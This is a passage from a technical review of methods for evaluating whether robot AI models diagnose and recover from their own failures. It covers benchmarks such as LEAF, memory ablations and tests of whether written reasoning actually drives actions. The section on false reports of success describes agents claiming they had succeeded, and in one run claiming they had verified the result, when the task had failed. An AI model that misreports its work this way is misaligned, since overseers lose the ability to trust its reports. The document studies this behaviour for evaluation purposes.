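| Advice matching its failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for other failures at the same task, with a different label where possible | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of advice for the task | 86.1% |

The advice helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for matched minus mismatched advice runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a modest benefit from matching is still possible. Extra text alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because repeating rules already in the prompt did not reproduce it. The useful part was apparently general guidance about the task, which the model could have had from the start. When Aphale and Singh gave the fixed advice before the first attempt on 700 new scenes, first-attempt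 success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, but they had also changed the wording of the request.

The same advice can mislead the model on another task. One template included the instruction to grasp objects at the centre, but a nut-insertion task required a grip on the rim. The model recovered from 82.5% of its failures on that task with the advice and 97.5% without it.

In an earlier experiment, the model wrote its own critique of the failed program and its log before trying again. It recovered 56.0% of failures, fewer than with plain retries. Of these tests, this one comes closest to reflection, but the result may not apply to more capable models. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered the same 52 of 55 failures with and without the lookup advice, so that test was too easy to show any benefit.

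VLA models may not act on a diagnosis at all. In the reruns by Park and colleagues, corrections did little better than opposite corrections, and both did worse than plain retries. Comparing the two kinds of correction with each other is fairer than comparing them with plain retries, because both reused the failed run's random seed while the plain retries used a new one.

Park and colleagues also had a second AI model watch the robot and advise it during the run. When the second model sent advice only after detecting a failure, average success for three general-purpose VLA models barely changed, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it sent an instruction at every check, success fell to 56.5%. Counting only the failures that the advice rescued would have missed this drop in overall success.

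### How many trials are enough

Robot trials are slow, and many demonstrations report 20 or fewer. Suppose a robot with error correction succeeds in 15 of 20 trials. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate p measured over n trials, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The robot might succeed only slightly more than half the time, or nearly nine times in ten. The 8 successes in 13 second tries from *Practice Is Not Free* give an even wider interval, from 36% to 82%.

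The difference between two success rates is less certain than either rate alone. If 20 separate trials without correction produce 11 successes, the correction appears to add 20 percentage points. But an interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about −9 to +45 points, so the evaluator cannot tell from these trials whether the correction helps.

Some scenes are harder than others, so pairing the trials removes some of the noise. The evaluator runs each scene once with the correction and once without, then uses McNemar's test on the scenes where the outcomes differ to check whether they favour one method more than chance would explain. In the example, both runs might succeed in 10 scenes and fail in 4, while only the corrected run succeeds in 5 and only the uncorrected run in 1. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time,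 so 20 pairs are still too few here.

Repeating each scene helps, but three runs of one scene are less informative than runs of three different scenes. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenes, keeping each scene's repeats together. A physical robot has no seed to reset, so the evaluator has to put the objects back as precisely as possible, for example on marked positions. Alternating corrected and uncorrected trials keeps a gradual change, such as a warming motor, from affecting only one group.

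Before starting, the evaluator should also write down the number of trials, the definition of success and what they will conclude from each outcome. Otherwise it is tempting to stop after a good run or exclude an awkward failure. *Practice Is Not Free* reports that the researchers excluded two attempts after seeing the data. Both lasted less than two seconds, and someone was still moving the cube by hand during them. The exclusion is reasonable, but readers can judge it only because the researchers disclosed when they made it.

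Early results often shrink in a larger test. In Sheng and colleagues' development runs, the corrector raised success by an average of 6.9 points across the four tasks, compared with 3.9 points in the main test on new scenes. On the task of placing an object to the right, one retrained version of the corrector gained 11.4 points on the first third of the scenes. They then specified a follow-up on the other two thirds, where it gained only 3.1 and 2.8 points. If they had stopped after the first third, they would have reported a second task on which correction worked well.

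### Failures that a second try cannot fix

A robot whose corrections do no better than a scripted retreat may still be diagnosing its failures, because those failures may be slips for which trying again is the right response. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in which only the arm is in an unfamiliar position from those in which the objects are too, such as a toppled cup. It argues that VLA models learn to infer the stage of a task from the arm's position, so a robot whose arm is hovering over the saucer may carry on with placing the cup even though it never picked the cup up. This could explain why moving the arm back often works without any diagnosis. But moving the arm back leaves a toppled cup on its side, and Zhao and colleagues train a separate skill to stand it up.

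Results from *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, suggest that traps are also harder for current models. After an attempt that failed through imprecision, the next try succeeded in 9% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and set-up. After an attempt with the wrong approach, the next try succeeded in 2% to 26% of cases, and the model again used a wrong approach in 38% to 76%. These figures don't show whether the models succeeded by diagnosing the failure or by chance. Retries without any memory of earlier attempts can help to separate the two. On Xie and colleagues' LEAF benchmark, such retries solved 14 of 57 failed cases, while retries with a full record of earlier attempts solved 36.

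Plain re-runs, without correction, can help an evaluator find failures where a diagnosis could matter. The evaluator can, for example, run each failed scene ten more times and keep the scenes that fail every time. Ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 28%, and some scenes will have been selected through bad luck. The main comparison therefore needs new plain re-runs of the selected scenes, alongside the scripted retreat and the robot's own correction.

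## Testing whether the robot finds the cause of its failure

If a robot fails every re-run of a scene, it has to change its approach. Xie and colleagues built the LEAF benchmark (November 2026) around such failures, which they call traps to distinguish them from slips. If the gripper closes beside a key, that is a slip, and another try may fix it. An example of a trap is a robot that holds the key firmly but turns it clockwise in a lock that opens only anticlockwise, where a better grip will not help.

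A retry loop or a scripted retreat returns the robot to the same strategy, so neither should get it past a trap except by luck. A robot that finds the cause of its failure can choose a strategy that addresses that cause.

### How LEAF hides a cause

LEAF has 40 tasks for a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper, each in three versions, for a total of 120 instances. The instructions state the goal but never the hidden cause of failure, which may be a transparent lid, an off-centre weight or a constant error in the gripper's position. Six longer tasks combine three causes each.

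Xie and colleagues ran two scripted controllers on every instance to confirm that it could be solved and that the trap worked. One was given the hidden cause and completed the task, while the other used the usual strategy and failed. An evaluator who sets a trap for a physical robot can check it the same way by steering the arm through the solution and then running the usual strategy several times.

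The main tests use agent-as-policy systems. After each command, the agent receives two camera images and the arm's measured position, but no hint about whether the task is going well. The attempt ends when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of its budget, and only then does the evaluator report success or failure. The scene then resets with the same hidden cause, except in six tasks that continue from the disturbed scene. The agent has up to three attempts and keeps its history between them. Each run has one of four outcomes:

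- clean success: the agent completes the first attempt without an error
- in-attempt recovery: it makes an error and repairs it within the first attempt
- cross-attempt recovery: it fails the first attempt and succeeds on the second or third
- failure: it fails every attempt

In one task, a thin card lies flat on a wooden board and the robot has to put it in a bin. The robot's fingers cannot pinch the card from above, so repeating that grasp will not work. In a run with GPT-6 Astra, the first attempt failed. After the reset, the agent slid the card until it stuck out over the edge of the board, gripped the overhanging part and put the card in the bin. The new strategy fits the cause of the failure. But people often pick up cards this way, so the model may have recalled a familiar trick once pinching had failed, without working out why it failed.

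### How often agents got past the traps

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of instances at the first attempt and on 86.7% within three. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reached 47.5% and 82.5%, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. The weakest of the six models, GPT-5.6-Sol, reached 7.5% and 20.0%. First-attempt success depended heavily on the kind of trap:

| Hidden cause | Example | Instances | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
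|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error in movement | The gripper always stops short of the commanded height | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Disturbance to put right | Lifting the ketchup knocks a box off its tray | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| Impossible strategy | The box is wider than the gripper can open | 12 | 92% | 75% |
| Misleading shape | A nearly invisible lid covers a box | 15 | 20% | 20% |
| Hidden physical property | A metal bar is heavier at one end | 36 | 33% | 33% |
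| Three causes in one task | A position error, a thin card and an off-centre tray | 18 | 28% | 22% |

Success on a later attempt does not show that the robot noticed its failure, because the evaluator has already announced that the first attempt failed. Success on the first attempt does not depend on that announcement, and 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes included a repair. However, some of those repairs fixed ordinary slips, such as a missed grasp, rather than problems caused by the trap built into the task.

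These systems often recover from failed actions. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, had GPT-6 Astra state an intention with every action on 12 benchmarks, then used the same model to judge whether each action had achieved its intention. At least one action had failed in 49.8% of successful runs. The agent corrected 38.9% of failed actions within ten further actions and 57.7% by the end of the run. It recovered from failed grasps more often than from misaligned parts.

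Only 0.2% of the failures in that study counted as wrong choices, but this category covers only actions that contradict the stated intention. If the stated intention is to turn a key clockwise and the agent does so, the critic does not record a wrong choice, even when the lock opens the other way. The study is therefore better evidence that agents detect failed movements than that they identify mistaken strategies.

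### Fine-tuned robot policies

Xie and colleagues also tested two VLA models and two world-action models. They trained these models on 511 successful runs of the single-cause tasks and tested them on one held-out instance of each of 31 tasks. They left out the tasks with three causes, as well as the constant movement errors, which did not affect these models' direct control of the arm.

The VLA model DM0.5-MEM had the highest first-attempt success rate of the four, succeeding on 5 of the 31 instances (16.1%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 33%). It succeeded on 6 within three attempts. On instances from its own training set, it solved only 11 of 62 on the first attempt, so unfamiliar scenes were not its only problem. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt on 47 of all 93 instances in the same four groups, or about 51%.

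π0.5 rose from 2 successes to 7 over three attempts. It keeps no record of earlier attempts, so the extra successes came from variation in its actions or, on tasks without a reset, from the changed scene. Success on a single attempt is ambiguous as well. The training runs already contained strategies that avoid the traps, and a policy can copy such a strategy without discovering why it works.

Adding failed runs to the training data, with each run labelled as a success or a failure, reduced the number of successes within three attempts from 7 to 2 for π0.5 and from 6 to 1 for DM0.5-MEM. The failed runs took up training time that would otherwise have gone to successful ones, so the result does not prove that robots can't learn from failures.

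### Telling the agent what went wrong

Xie and colleagues wanted to distinguish failures to diagnose a problem from failures to fix it. They took eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties and collected each model's failed first attempts. There were 15 for Opus 5.5, 14 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a less capable Anthropic model. A fresh copy of the agent then made one more attempt at each instance, with one of four amounts of information. The researchers ran the whole experiment twice.

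| Information about the failed attempt | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| The measured error as well, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| The hidden cause as well | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A repair that works as well | 83% | 86% | 58% |

All three models recovered more than twice as often when told the cause of a failure as when told only that they had failed. Being told the cause did not tell them how to move, so for the two leading models the main obstacle was usually finding the cause. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in 39% of runs when told the cause, partly because it handled objects less reliably. It kept hold of the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

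In one task, the extra information changed what the robot did. The robot has to sort coloured cubes into two boxes, but a clear lid covers the blue box. An Opus 5.5 agent that knew only that the last attempt had failed lowered a cube towards the blue box, and the arm stopped about 1.6 cm above its target. In its log, the agent attributed this to the front wall of the box. It moved the cube inwards, but the arm stopped at the same height. The agent then let go of the cube and used its remaining commands for small sideways adjustments.

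Another copy of the agent learned that cubes released over that box land on a lid. It closed its empty gripper and lowered it slowly until the gripper touched something. It used the height measured there to place the gripper against the edge of the lid, then pushed the lid off and put both blue cubes in the box.

Agents seldom made such a change on their own. Four models made 36 attempts at this task, and none removed the lid. In another task, a card on a shelf is heavier at one end and falls if the robot slides that end out first. After seeing it fall, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the same end out first in 10 of 11 retries. When retrying, they typically changed the speed or moved the gripper slightly, as a retry loop might.

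The feedback experiment comes close to the test that the definition of reflection calls for, because agents given a diagnosis changed their action to fit it. However, the experiment did not give any agents a false diagnosis. In Aphale and Singh's experiment, advice meant for a different failure worked as well as matching advice. An evaluator could therefore tell some agents, falsely, that the floor of the blue box is sticky. If their response depends on the content of the diagnosis, they should leave the lid alone and fail.

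### Taking the memory away

Xie and colleagues had a fresh copy of the agent retry tasks with no memory of earlier attempts, to find out how much of the improvement on later attempts came from just trying again. These retries serve the same purpose as placebo re-runs, and they work only on the 34 tasks that reset.

On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts. Within three attempts, it reached 62% with memory-free retries and 86% when it kept its history. Opus 5.5 rose from 44% to 58% without memory and to 79% with it. Without the memory-free control, an evaluator would have credited GPT-6 Astra's entire 41-point gain to learning from failure, although retrying without memory produced about 17 of those points.

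The 57 failed cases in which full history raised recoveries from 14 to 36 were all from Opus 5.5. Fresh agents that received only the camera images and verdicts from earlier attempts recovered 22 cases, and those that also received the robot's measured positions and status messages recovered 29. Adding the earlier agent's commands, reasoning and notes brought the total to 36, but Xie and colleagues do not report the difference between 29 and 36 as statistically significant. The physical record clearly helped, but the evidence that the agent's written reasoning also helped is weaker.

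Memory can also help a robot that hasn't diagnosed its failure. If a key will not turn clockwise, a robot that remembers this can try the other direction without knowing what blocked the key. In a task with only two plausible strategies, this process of elimination works as well as understanding the cause.

To tell reflective planning from scripted behaviour, an evaluator can prepare two hidden causes that produce the same first failure. For example, a key may stall because the lock turns the other way or because the key is not fully inserted. A robot that works through a list of alternatives will try them in the same order in both cases. A robot that diagnoses the failure should first test which cause is present, such as by pressing the key gently inwards, and then choose the repair that fits the result.

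*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested the effect of memory outside robotics by restarting AI models after they had failed an on-screen puzzle about unscrewing bolts. Some kept their history, some kept a structured account of what they had done and why it might have failed, and some started afresh. The type of memory had no detectable effect on how often they completed the puzzle. None of the written accounts identified the actual cause of failure, which was that the free holes had run out. Remembering a failure may be of little use if the agent has the wrong explanation for it.

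### Undone steps and false reports of success

Several of LEAF's findings suggest that these agents do not keep reviewing their plans. In 13 tasks, the evaluator recorded when a later action undid a completed step, for example when closing a lid knocked blocks off their marks. This happened in 36% of attempts by Opus 5.5 and in about half of those by GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5. The agents restored everything they had undone in only 10% to 32% of these cases, depending on the model. They seldom rechecked a step after marking it complete in their plans.

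Agents also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. In the task with the clear lid and another with a phone that is longer than it looks, they reported success in 85% of their failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had mentioned something unexpected in 69% of these false reports, then explained it away as normal. In one run, Opus 5.5 mistook the lid for the floor of the box, released the cubes and reported that it had verified their positions.

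Opus 5.5 also helped to label these logs, though people reviewed every label. The figures are based on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose their actions. The simulator's record of where the cubes were still shows that the false reports were false.

Only 14% of the false reports followed a fresh look at the scene after the last release, but checking more carefully was not enough. When the researchers told Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal, its success rate rose only from 0% to 13%. When they told it the cause, the rate was 88%. An agent that mistakes a lid for the floor of a box can look again and reach the same conclusion. It has to consider that the surface may be something else, then test this by touching or pushing it.

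### What written rules can add

Xie and colleagues turned these findings into LEAF-Lite, a harness that consists only of additional instructions. It rests on three principles:

- Before an action that is hard to reverse, such as releasing an object, test the assumption behind it with a small, reversible movement.
- After each completed step, check all the earlier ones again, and check the whole goal before reporting success.
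- After a failed attempt, write down what happened and change at least one decisive choice, such as the object, the order or the direction, instead of only the speed or a small offset.

The researchers tested LEAF-Lite with GPT-6.1-Sol, another OpenAI model. First-attempt success rose from 47.5% to 52.5%, and success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%. The agent restored undone steps 60% of the time, up from 25%, and its rate of false success reports fell from 22% to 14%. It also processed about 30% less text per run. The gains may be smaller on other tasks because the researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on these tasks.

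The rules do not mention any task or hidden cause, so they are not a script for opening a lock or removing a lid. They do fix part of the process by specifying when the agent should run a test, when it should look back and when it must change something. The model still has to work out which assumption is false and what to do instead. If it does, the reflection comes from the model and its instructions together, and an evaluator's conclusion applies only to that combination. Because the rules improved the results, a model that does poorly with ordinary instructions may still be able to reflect.

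A less favourable explanation is that the third principle simply makes the agent try alternatives. If the heavy end of a card falls off the shelf, an agent that must change its choice will slide out the other end, whatever it thinks went wrong. LEAF-Lite solved 6 more instances than the plain agent on the first attempt but 18 more within three, so most of its advantage appeared after a failed attempt, when this principle applies. Because the researchers tested the principles as a set, their results do not separate the two explanations. Comparing LEAF-Lite with an agent that has only the third principle, on tasks with many plausible alternatives but only one that works, would help to separate them.

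### Starting from a stored failure

LEAF tests each robot on its own mistakes, so different robots may face different situations. Other benchmarks store the situation after a failure and place every robot in it. This makes the robots easier to compare, but they have not experienced what led to the failure and do not have to notice when it happened.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,178 situations from the failures of six learned policies on the LIBERO tasks and sorts them by what the robot has to do next. On one group of tasks, a version of OpenVLA-OFT retrained for the study succeeded in 56.9% of cases where it had to repeat the action, 30.8% where it had to adapt the action to an object that had moved, 8.9% where it had to put the object right first, and 3.9% where it had to clear something else out of the way. Some policies' success rates did not fall from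 each category to the next, and there were fewer examples of the harder cases. But in the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies succeeded when something else was in the way.

The videos suggest why. In one run, the gripper missed a bowl and carried on to the plate, still empty. In another, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle, and the robot kept reaching for the bottle instead of moving the bowl, even though its training had included recoveries.

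Training on human-guided recoveries transferred poorly to the robots' own mistakes. After Liu and colleagues added 3,184 of these recoveries to the training data, the VLA model GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 21.2% of the stored failures, up from 17.8%. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, where it had to detect and correct its own errors, its success rate rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. A robot may therefore learn what to do in a familiar failed scene without getting much better at handling failures as they arise.

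*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recreates each failure by replaying the actions that led to it, then hands control to the robot under test. Its 2,000 situations come from two simulators, with 200 from each used for testing. A high score on the ordinary task is a poor guide to recovery. One policy, UnifoLM, succeeded in 98.83% of ordinary runs on LIBERO but recovered in only 48.00% of the failed situations, while π0.5 succeeded in 94.17% of ordinary runs and recovered in 64.40% of the failed situations.

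In the other simulator, RoboTwin, policies recovered from situations they had caused themselves in only 15% to 20% of trials. The best other policy recovered from the same situations in 58% to 70% of trials, so a solution usually existed. Part of this gap comes from how Li and colleagues selected the situations and the comparison policy. They chose situations from which the original policy failed to recover, then compared it with the best of five others. They also kept only situations in which a set of four policies, including the original, had succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials. The percentages therefore apply to this selected set, not to failures in general.

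π0.5's recovery rate on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 74.0% when it started 30 steps before the selected point. Unlike a physical retreat, this also returned the objects to their earlier positions. Starting earlier raised the rate by making the situation easier, without any diagnosis of the failure.

Stored failures are useful for testing whether a robot can see what has changed and choose a suitable next step. They are less useful for causes that the robot can discover only by acting, such as friction or a hidden weight. For those, the robot has to touch the object, or the evaluator has to give it the record of the failed attempt.

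### When there is only a video

Sometimes an evaluator has only a video of the robot and cannot set a trap. The coding rules in *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), developed for simulated robots, can make judgements from the video more consistent. Three people first decide whether the robot made a visible error. If at least two think it did, all three judge the three kinds of response below, and the majority decides. If the robot made no error, they leave the run out because it had nothing to recover from.

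The last column applies the rules to the robot arm that closed its gripper beside the cup, moved two centimetres to the left and tried again.

| Response | Counts if the robot | Does not count if the robot | The missed cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Stops the sequence, looks again, checks its grasp or makes a clearly different movement | Carries on as though the action had worked | Yes, because the arm does not carry on with an empty gripper |
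| Online correction | Corrects a developing error before it becomes a failure | Lets the error develop into a failure | No, because the gripper had already closed and missed |
| Post-failure adjustment | Reassesses the scene and changes its view, approach or measurements before retrying, even if the retry fails | Repeats the action without a meaningful change, or gives up when it could still recover | Probably, because the arm changed its position |

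A robot's statement that it failed is evidence of error detection only if its behaviour changes too. For example, a robot that says "I missed the cup" but still carries its empty gripper to the table has not shown that it detected the miss.

It is useful to code error detection, correction and adjustment after failure separately because they do not always occur together. Among runs with an error, Qwen3.8-max detected the error in 73.6% and corrected it before it became a failure in 46.7%. GPT-5.6-terra detected the error in 72.6% but corrected it in time in only 26.6%. Gemini-3.6 almost never corrected an error in time, but it adjusted its approach after a failure in 61.9% of runs with an error, more than any other model.

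All three annotators agreed on more than 96% of the judgements for each response. They had the robot's commands and the simulator's feedback as well as the camera images, so people who have only a video may agree less often. Agreement also does not show that the robot understood its error, because the hand-written retry loop would receive the same codes for the missed cup as a robot that had diagnosed a misaligned camera.

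An evaluator can also note whether the robot changed a decisive choice, such as which object it grasped or which way it pushed, or only its speed or position. This would not settle the case of the cup, because a small shift is the right correction for a misaligned camera. A second video in which the cup slips out of the fingers would help. If the arm again moves two centimetres to the left, the robot is more likely to be running a fixed retry.

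## Testing whether stated reasoning and imagined futures drive the action

Some robots write out their reasoning, so an evaluator may have the sentence "the grasp failed, I will approach from the left" as well as a video of the arm moving left. The network may have selected the movement from the camera image alone and produced the sentence alongside it, so the sentence does not by itself show the diagnosis that reflection requires. The same doubt applies to the LEAF logs in which agents mentioned an anomaly and explained it away, and to robots that generate pictures of the future before they move.

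### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Embodied chain-of-thought is text in which a robot model states its observations and plan before acting. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Other AI models annotate recorded robot movements with a plan, the current subtask, the direction of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and the objects. A VLA model then learns to write such text before producing the action. The text becomes part of the input from which the model produces the action, so it can influence the movement. But the model also receives the camera image and the instruction, so it can produce the action without using the text.

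Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. A robot can have one without the other. Training a network to write "the cup is left of the plate" may teach it to locate cups, even if it later picks its movements without using the sentence. If a robot writes that a handle is on the right when it is on the left, and misses because it acted on that sentence, its reasoning is faithful but harmful. Faithfulness matters more for judging reflection, because the robot has to change its plan for the reason it identified.

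### Overwriting one step of the plan

An evaluator can test faithfulness by changing one step of the model's written reasoning while holding the camera image, the instruction and the random seed fixed. The model writes its reasoning up to a chosen step, the evaluator replaces that step with a different one, and the model then writes the remaining steps and acts. Keeping the original later steps would make the result hard to interpret, because they would contradict the new step.

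Foutter and colleagues state the condition formally. Let o be the observation, z₁ to zₙ the steps of the reasoning, and a the action. If the evaluator replaces step k with z′, a faithful policy satisfies

p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | zₙ)],

where "do" marks a value that the evaluator has forced, and E averages over the later steps that the model writes after z′. The observation appears on the left but not on the right. Once the evaluator has replaced the step, the image should have no other route to the action.

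In the driving system, z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a manoeuvre and z₃ names it. Suppose the road ahead is clear and the model writes "keep lane". If the evaluator changes that manoeuvre to "turn right", the planned path has to turn right, even though the image still suggests going straight. If the evaluator instead changes the justification to "the car ahead has stopped", the model should write a manoeuvre such as braking, and the path should slow down.

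This condition is too strict for most robot arms if taken literally. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that one written step can cover many chunks of actions, and that language conveys exact geometry poorly. An arm that has written "pick up the cup" still needs the image to find the cup. A practical test should therefore check only what the text specifies, such as the object or the direction.

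To help interpret the result, the evaluator can also remove the text during the run, and can compare the model with one that never trained on such text.

| Role of the text | Overwriting it during the run | Removing it during the run | Training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The action stays the same | Little change | Little change |
| Used | The action follows the new text | Success falls if nothing else supplies the same information | Depends on whether the text was any help |
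| Useful only in training | Little change, if the model still writes text | Little change | Success falls |

Removing text can give misleading results if the model always had text in training, because its absence is unfamiliar and may itself cause failures. Chen and colleagues avoided this by leaving the text out of some training examples, so the same model could run with or without it.

### Text that changes the action

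The cleanest test on a robot arm comes from Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before each chunk of ten actions, on ten simulated LIBERO tasks that share one scene. Because the scene is compatible with all ten goals, the robot has to learn from words which one to pursue. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials of each combination and scored success on the original task:

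| Instruction | Stated reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same altered instruction and starting positions. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8), with gains on all ten tasks. The drop in the second row could come from confusion, since any odd text might disturb the model. But confusion can't explain why correct reasoning restored success at the original task, because that reasoning was the only input that still named the original goal.

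The reasoning text was not the only influence, however. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success with the correct reasoning would fall 5 to 15 points short of the normal rate, but it fell 38 points short. The altered instruction may have kept some direct influence on the action, or the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning may have disrupted the model. On the three other groups of LIBERO tasks, where the goal is easier to infer from the scene, replacing names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. An evaluator who ran the test only on those tasks might conclude that the reasoning has little effect on the model's actions.

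Inserting text can also change behaviour even when the wording stays the same. Trinh and colleagues' method accidentally doubled the markers around the reasoning. When they reinserted the model's own text this way at one moment of one task, the first action changed by at most 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. They did not measure the effect on success. An evaluator should run whole trials with the robot's own text reinserted, as a form of placebo re-run.

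People can correct a robot by changing its stated reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite the study that introduced embodied chain-of-thought, which used a person's feedback to rewrite the robot's reasoning once per run. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Part of that gain might come from interrupting the robot or from the extra information, so it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the comparison with a fixed instruction.

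A model may use its written reasoning for one decision and hardly at all for another. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that chooses a direction in one task and plots a path in another. When they replaced its reasoning with text that did not fit the scene, its score for directions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept its own text but randomly inverted the words for directions, the score was 16.80%. The average error of the plotted path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres with the replacement text and to 1.88 metres with the inverted words, so the path evidently came mostly from the image.

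Overwriting the reasoning shows that the written conclusion controls the answer, but even the large drop doesn't show that the written argument produced that conclusion. The model may have chosen a direction while processing the image, before it wrote anything, and then copied that direction from its reasoning into its answer. To test whether the argument produced the conclusion, an evaluator has to change an earlier step, such as the description of the scene, and let the model write the conclusion again.

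### Text that the robot ignores

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, found that text had much less influence on the actions of the VLA model π0.5. They trained it on recorded movements annotated with the current situation, the effect the next action should have and the action itself. When they gave the model conflicting text for the same image, its predicted actions changed little. They suggest that in ordinary training examples the image and instruction already determine the right action, so a network can learn to predict it without relying on the text.

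The researchers therefore replaced about 5% of the training texts with ones that contradicted the recorded movement. For these examples, they added a penalty

max(0, m − d)²,

where d is the average difference between the model's action and the recorded one, and m is a chosen margin. If m is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the penalty is 0.09. It disappears once the two actions differ by at least 0.5. This discourages the model from ignoring the text, but it rewards any sufficiently different action, including one that has nothing to do with the new text. An evaluator should therefore measure whether the arm moves as the text specifies, as Park and colleagues did with opposite corrections, and not just whether it moves differently.

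The finding doesn't apply to all robot models. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world-action model with a larger language component, already produced distinct actions for conflicting texts, and the penalty did not measurably help it. On a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, the full training method raised success from 28.0% to 45.3% for π0.5 and from 36.8% to 48.8% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. In these runs, a separate AI model wrote the reasoning from the camera images, so any diagnosis in the reasoning came from that model.

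### Text that helps only in training

Chen and colleagues trained a model on reasoning text but left the text out of some examples. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the model succeeded about 90% of the time without writing reasoning during the run. A model that always wrote its reasoning did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed a standard VLA model. Adding meaningless tokens to give the network more computation did not improve performance. The benefit on these tasks therefore seems to come from what the network learned by training on the text.

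On real robots, the model that wrote out its reasoning still did best. The versions that wrote no text at run time also beat standard VLA models and ran about three times as fast. The same kind of text can therefore be unnecessary in one setting and useful in another, so an evaluator should test removing it on the tasks that matter to them.

Lin and colleagues separated the two roles by having the model choose an action before explaining it, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. The driving model scored 74.50% for directions with the explanation last, 72.14% with the reasoning first and 73.49% with no text. On LIBERO-90, the VLA model OpenVLA succeeded in 69.2% of runs when it explained itself afterwards and 67.1% when it reasoned first, compared with an earlier published figure of 62.0% for a model without reasoning.

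The differences are small, and the models differed in training as well as in the order of their output. Still, in one driving case the written reasoning strongly influenced the choice but slightly lowered the score, so showing that a robot acts on its reasoning doesn't show that it needs it. A less thoroughly trained version of the same model did better when it reasoned first, rising from 63.73% to 68.89%.

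### When the text and the action merely agree

Many evaluators can read a robot's reasoning but cannot change it, though they can still check whether it fits the scene and the action. Foutter and colleagues developed such checks after comparing two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes its reasoning. The later version had extra training that rewarded better driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the image.

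The later version often planned a more accurate path even where its reasoning was no better or had got worse. But its sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its reasoning had also improved, so Foutter and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and path inconclusive. The comparison does show that better driving is not evidence of better reasoning. The stated reasoning may still have been faithful, because training may have taught the model to turn the same reasoning into a better path.

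Their five checks follow the reasoning from the image to the path, and a response passes overall only if it passes all five. The researchers then trained a planner in different ways and applied the checks to its responses on about 20,000 new scenes. The table shows how often the responses passed after training that rewarded an accurate path, a match with an expert's reasoning, or both an accurate path and consistency. The examples of failures are illustrative.

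| Check | Example of a failure | Accurate path | Expert match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the image | It mentions a green light, but the light is red | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| The justification fits the description | The road is described as empty, but the reason for stopping is a pedestrian | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| The manoeuvre fits the justification | A pedestrian is crossing, so the car will accelerate | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
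| The path fits the manoeuvre | The manoeuvre is a right turn, but the path is straight | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| The path fits the justification | The car must slow for a cyclist, but it speeds up | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

The researchers rewarded consistency using a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model trained to estimate the probability c that a response passes each check. They added the logarithm of each probability to the reward for driving accurately. A check with c = 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.1, while a clear contradiction with c = 0.1 lowers it by about 2.3. The planner trained with the critic passed all five checks 4 percentage points more often than the planner trained to match an expert's reasoning, and 18 points more often than the one trained only on the path. Its path error was about 4% higher than the path-only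 planner's.

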